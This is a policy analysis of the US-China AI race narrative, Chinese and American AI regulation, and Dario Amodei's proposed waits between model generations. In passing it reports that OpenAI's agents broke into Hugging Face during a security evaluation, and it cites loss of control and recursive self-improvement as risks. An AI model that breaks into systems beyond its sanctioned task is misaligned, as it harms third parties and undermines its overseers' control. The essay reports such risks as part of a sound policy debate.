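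This is a secondhand account of one remark by an unnamed person. The speaker described an argument becoming harder to make inside China, which is presumably how a self-fulfilling race would begin, but the remark doesn't show that any official changed a decision. As a Chinese advocate of safety rules talking to an American visitor, the speaker also had a reason to stress the harm done by American rhetoric. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance that called for international solidarity, so official policy did not visibly harden that week.

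The effects of American words on China would be hard to separate from the effects of American actions. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and it has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. American experts quoted in The Wire China essay say that export controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance. If Beijing does begin to race, losing access to chips will probably have influenced it more than speeches did. The export controls that China drafted in October 2026 could be a response to American controls, a precaution against misuse, or both.

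The clearest case of one country's words changing the other's policy is the American reaction to China's 2017 AI plan, a public document with ambitious targets. Many Americans read it as the start of a race, and Congress soon created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). This is some support for the idea that race talk can make a rival race, though the plan also came with real investment.

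The effect of the race narrative is easier to see inside the United States, where it makes co-operation with China politically risky but has not ruled it out. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for co-operation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Yet the Wall Street Journal reported the following week that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead.

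### Critics who disagree about AGI

The critics agree that the race narrative is harmful but disagree about what the race would lead to. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats AGI as a myth that companies use to cut short other arguments about AI. On this view, the goal of the race is imaginary, and the real harm is that companies gain money, energy and political power from it.

The premise that AGI is impossible looked stronger a few years ago. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, note that AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building new AI systems, which may be the early stage of the self-improvement that AGI believers predicted. They also cite a 2026 article in *Nature* for the claim that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. AI Now may still be right about how companies use the promise of AGI, but critics who rely on AGI being impossible now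 have a weak case.

Rendall and colleagues oppose racing because they take AGI seriously. They argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers. The first is that it could lose. The second is that it could stumble into a war, because AI is much harder to count than missiles, and two governments that each overrate their own systems may both expect to win. A crisis over Taiwan, where much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made, would be especially dangerous. The third is that AI could escape human control. A recent incident supports this concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

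They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that an American government with a lead would choose to slow down. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, they propose sharing safety research with China, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

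Ó hÉigeartaigh is on this side of the dispute, which carries a risk that AI Now's position does not. The more convincingly a critic describes what superintelligence could do, the more attractive it may look to a government that expects to control it. The warning works only if leaders in Washington and Beijing also accept that they might fail to control it.

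## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Even if China is racing as hard as it can, American safety rules will affect the outcome only if they slow American developers significantly. Opponents of the rules say this could happen in four ways. Compliance takes money and staff away from building models, and start-ups have the least to spare. Reviews delay products in a field where a few months matter. State laws may conflict. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that a "patchwork" of them risked "bogging down innovation", and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Investors and researchers may also move to countries with lighter rules.

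These mechanisms affect different kinds of rule in different ways.

| Kind of rule | How it could slow a developer |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Staff time and a later launch |
| Transparency | Paperwork, which multiplies if each state wants different reports |
| Privacy | Less data for training, or more expensive data |
| Antitrust | Fewer acquisitions and, after a break-up, less money for any one company to spend on chips |
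| Copyright | Payments for training data, or the loss of some of it |
| Data-centre permits | Later access to computing power, for both training and use |

A month of testing before launch costs a company revenue and may send customers to a rival, which matters in the diffusion race. It has much less effect on when the next model is ready, because the laboratory's researchers can usually keep using the finished one during the tests. A late data centre delays both launches and the development of new models. For anyone who fears that China will build AGI first, slow permits for data centres are therefore a greater concern than tests before release.

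### Abiri on the "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest reply to the case for deregulation. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a government should win first and regulate later, because each extra month of speed does more for national security than any risk reduction from early oversight. The belief rests on three assumptions, all of which Abiri thinks are false: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

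He cites Stanford's annual AI Index as evidence against a lasting American lead. The index put the best American model 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and far more private investment over that period.

Arbel and Tokson explain why leads in AI tend to be short. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades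 because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

If Chinese laboratories learn from American ones, safety rules that delay American models would partly delay Chinese models too. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. Nobody outside the company could have collected such exchanges from a model still in testing.

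Opponents of regulation can argue that an American lead of a few months is too small to risk on safety checks. Arbel and Tokson accept that the lead is useful, but reply that one which disappears so quickly was never worth much. They think the government should weigh it against other goods, as it does when it regulates medicines, cars or coal-fired power stations. Their argument fails only if a lead of a few months could be decisive, as Leopold Aschenbrenner believes.

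Abiri's evidence that good rules do little to slow innovation comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms test new services under supervision, and they reached the market 40% faster than through the usual approval process. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade after 2012. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tended to encourage innovation.

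The first two examples show that a well-run regulator is faster than a slow one, but the companies are comparing regulation with no regulation. A 9.9-month review could also use up the whole American lead in AI. Abiri offers an investor survey as early evidence about AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He concedes that bad rules are expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and small banks suffered most.

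Abiri tests the third assumption, about security, over three periods. For the near term, he focuses on cheap disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The usual remedies are labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and legal liability for those who ignore foreseeable harm. All three need rules, so he concludes that deregulation helps the attackers. A Russian intelligence unit running its own model would ignore an American labelling law, but Abiri is probably right that such rules do more good than harm, since they fall mainly on platforms and would hardly slow the development of frontier models.

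Abiri fears that, over the medium term, AI will help many more people make biological weapons. Governments could require developers to test models for this ability and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A developer under pressure to release first will skimp on the tests. This is his strongest security argument, because a terrorist who uses an American model to make a pathogen threatens Americans whether or not the United States is ahead of China. Its weakness is that American rules do not cover foreign models that anyone can download and alter. Abiri accepts that one country's rules will not be enough.

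Abiri answers three long-term arguments for reaching AGI first. One is that democracies must build AGI before others do to give it good values. He replies that rivals would soon steal or copy it and remove the safeguards. Another is that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, but he thinks they already have plenty of misbehaving models and lack a theory of how to fix them. The third is that a leader's advantage compounds while its safety discoveries help everyone, including its rivals. Abiri replies that countries that regulated nuclear, chemical and biological technology early gained from doing so. That history is less reassuring than he suggests, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

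### What Europe's experience shows

American opponents of regulation often point to Europe. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025), Vice President JD Vance told the European Union in 2025 that it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School disputes this explanation. She argues that American companies owe their success to deeper features of the American legal and technological system, which the EU has failed to reproduce. According to Abiri's summary, Bradford blames Europe's weakness mainly on shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

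The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018. The industry's evidence about companies leaving also fits her account fairly well. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for start-ups, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. In its evidence to Parliament, the group stressed shortages of specialist talent and of capital for growing companies.

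Bradford accepts that digital rules impose costs, especially on smaller firms, but her argument is about which causes matter most over decades. Regulation could explain little of Europe's long decline and still matter when two countries are a few months apart. Her work therefore weakens Vance's example more than it weakens the general worry about delay.

The rules that already cover frontier models would provide better evidence. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Neither Abiri nor Arbel and Tokson report a measured cost or delay from either set of rules, and the company warnings they quote are predictions. The rules have not stopped progress, since Dario Amodei wrote in September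 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. This puts a rough limit on the harm they could have done, but such a general impression would not reveal a small delay.

### China's own rules

The claim that regulation would handicap only the United States wrongly assumes that Chinese companies are unregulated. Matt Sheehan, who co-directs research on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years. He adds that China largely caught up with the United States during that time.

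China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, then restrictions on deepfakes. The most important regulation, on generative AI, took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer a model to the public must register it with the government and screen its training data. It must also test the model with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from age discrimination to "incitement to subvert state power". The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users.

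At first, the rules caused delays. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, for about six months. Approvals then sped up, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 generative AI services. Sheehan credits this partly to China's habit of passing narrow rules quickly and revising them, and partly to regulators who learned about the technology by meeting often with companies.

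In his view, access to capital, talented researchers and computing power matters far more than policy, and he does not claim that regulation helped China catch up. China trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba can build at a large scale. He thinks American companies regained some of their advantage over the year to June 2026 partly because they have much more money and computing power.

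The comparison with American proposals is only partly fair. China's tests are mainly about censorship, and a laboratory can teach a model to avoid forbidden subjects without solving the harder problem of keeping it from helping someone build a weapon. The 2023 regulation also covers only services offered to the public, so a company can train a model and use it in its own research without passing the tests.

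Beijing can adjust the regulatory burden on its companies when it wants to. The final version of the 2023 regulation dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, and Reuters called the result "far less onerous". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri quotes, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. An American company could not count on such leniency, and it might have to deal with lawsuits and several state governments as well as a federal agency.

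Chinese companies were also catching up, which is easier than leading, and they might have done it faster without rules. Sheehan's example refutes the claim that strict rules before release make a country uncompetitive, but it cannot show how many months those rules delayed Chinese companies. It is most relevant to proposals for tests before release, such as the voluntary 30-day review in Trump's June order, which is much less demanding than China's rules.

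### One Chinese model, two conclusions

Both sides cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence. David Sacks used it to defend Trump's decision to revoke Joe Biden's AI order, and thought China obviously would not burden its companies in the same way. But China's rules for generative AI had taken effect two months before Biden signed his order, though their requirements were different.

Some critics of deregulation, including Sheehan, cite DeepSeek to show that a company can flourish under strict rules. Others cite it to show that American leads are short-lived. Abiri stresses that DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on training, against roughly $100 million for comparable American work, though he notes that the full development cost was probably much higher.

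R1 is good evidence that a Chinese laboratory could match a leading American model within months, but it provides very little evidence about the effects of regulation. To support his conclusion, Sacks would need examples of American work that the reporting rules in Biden's order delayed. Sheehan can use DeepSeek to show that success under regulation is possible, but any stronger conclusion would require knowing how the company would have done without Chinese rules.

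### How large the American lead is

The most quoted figures on the American lead come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. In May 2023 the best American model scored more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026 the American lead had fallen to 2.7%.

The points measure how often people prefer one model to another, so that percentage is easy to misread. If the leading model had 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and the scoring formula implies that people would choose its answer about 56% of the time. With a 300-point lead, they would choose it about 85% of the time. So the gap has become small, at least for the kinds of questions people ask on the site. But it is slightly larger than the 1.7% Stanford reported for February 2025, which fits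 Sheehan's view that the United States has recovered some ground.

A lead measured in months is more useful for judging delays. A Brookings article on the two countries' strategies puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind, with a clear American advantage on long tasks that models do on their own. Anthropic gives the same estimate. Both estimates are vague, and the true gap probably varies by skill.

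The United States leads China by much more in resources than in model performance. In the latest Stanford figures, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing power, which determines how many people and companies can use AI and how intensively. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, likewise told a House committee that Chinese companies are short of computing power and capital.

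If computing power is the main American advantage, testing and transparency rules have little effect on it, while export controls and permits for data centres and power plants have a much larger effect.

### The dispute over a 60- to 90-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, and about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

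On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside each laboratory, and would limit the speed of AI self-improvement. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His plan would also let US states pass stricter laws in most areas, so it would not end the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI and Google complained about.

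Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs and that the system would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. In VandeHei and Allen's account, he objected to the plan's effect on competition between American companies and did not mention China.

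Some critics of the industry share his suspicion of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether AI companies should police themselves at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

The fixed-cost argument is reasonable for audits and resident evaluators, which a small laboratory would find harder to pay for. Congress could address much of this problem by exempting smaller developers, though VandeHei and Allen note that small models carry risks too. The argument is much weaker against the waiting period, because a company that waits loses research time, and the company with the strongest model has the most to lose.

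The wait is also the part of the plan that could most affect the American lead, because it restricts what a laboratory does with a model before anyone else has it. The time lost depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it would let a laboratory work 1.5 times as fast, the work done with the old model during a 90-day wait would have taken 60 days with the new one, so the laboratory loses 30 days. If the new model would triple its speed, it loses 60 days.

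The rule would apply to each major new model, so the losses add up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. The table shows the total delay under that assumption.

| Length of each wait | New model would speed research up 1.5 times | New model would triple research speed |
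|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 4 months | 8 months |
| 90 days | 6 months | 12 months |

A single wait would fit easily within a lead of several months, but six could use up the whole lead if Chinese laboratories kept up their pace. They might slow down, because they rely partly on copying American models. But if a company released its new model during a wait, a Chinese laboratory could begin learning from it before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it to develop the next one.

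Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait of its own, 14 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. The company evidently considers a delay of that size acceptable even while it competes with OpenAI as well as with China.

Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, according to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is convincing for tests, audits and a short wait, but less so for the slowdown he wants. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, and a delay that long exceeds most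 estimates of the current lead.

To slow down by a year and stay ahead, the United States would need either a wider lead or a matching slowdown in China. Amodei is trying for both. He supports three bills to tighten chip controls, which Anthropic thinks could help widen the lead to a year or two, and he wants an agreement with Beijing on AI safety. So far the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, which would not limit how fast either country develops AI.
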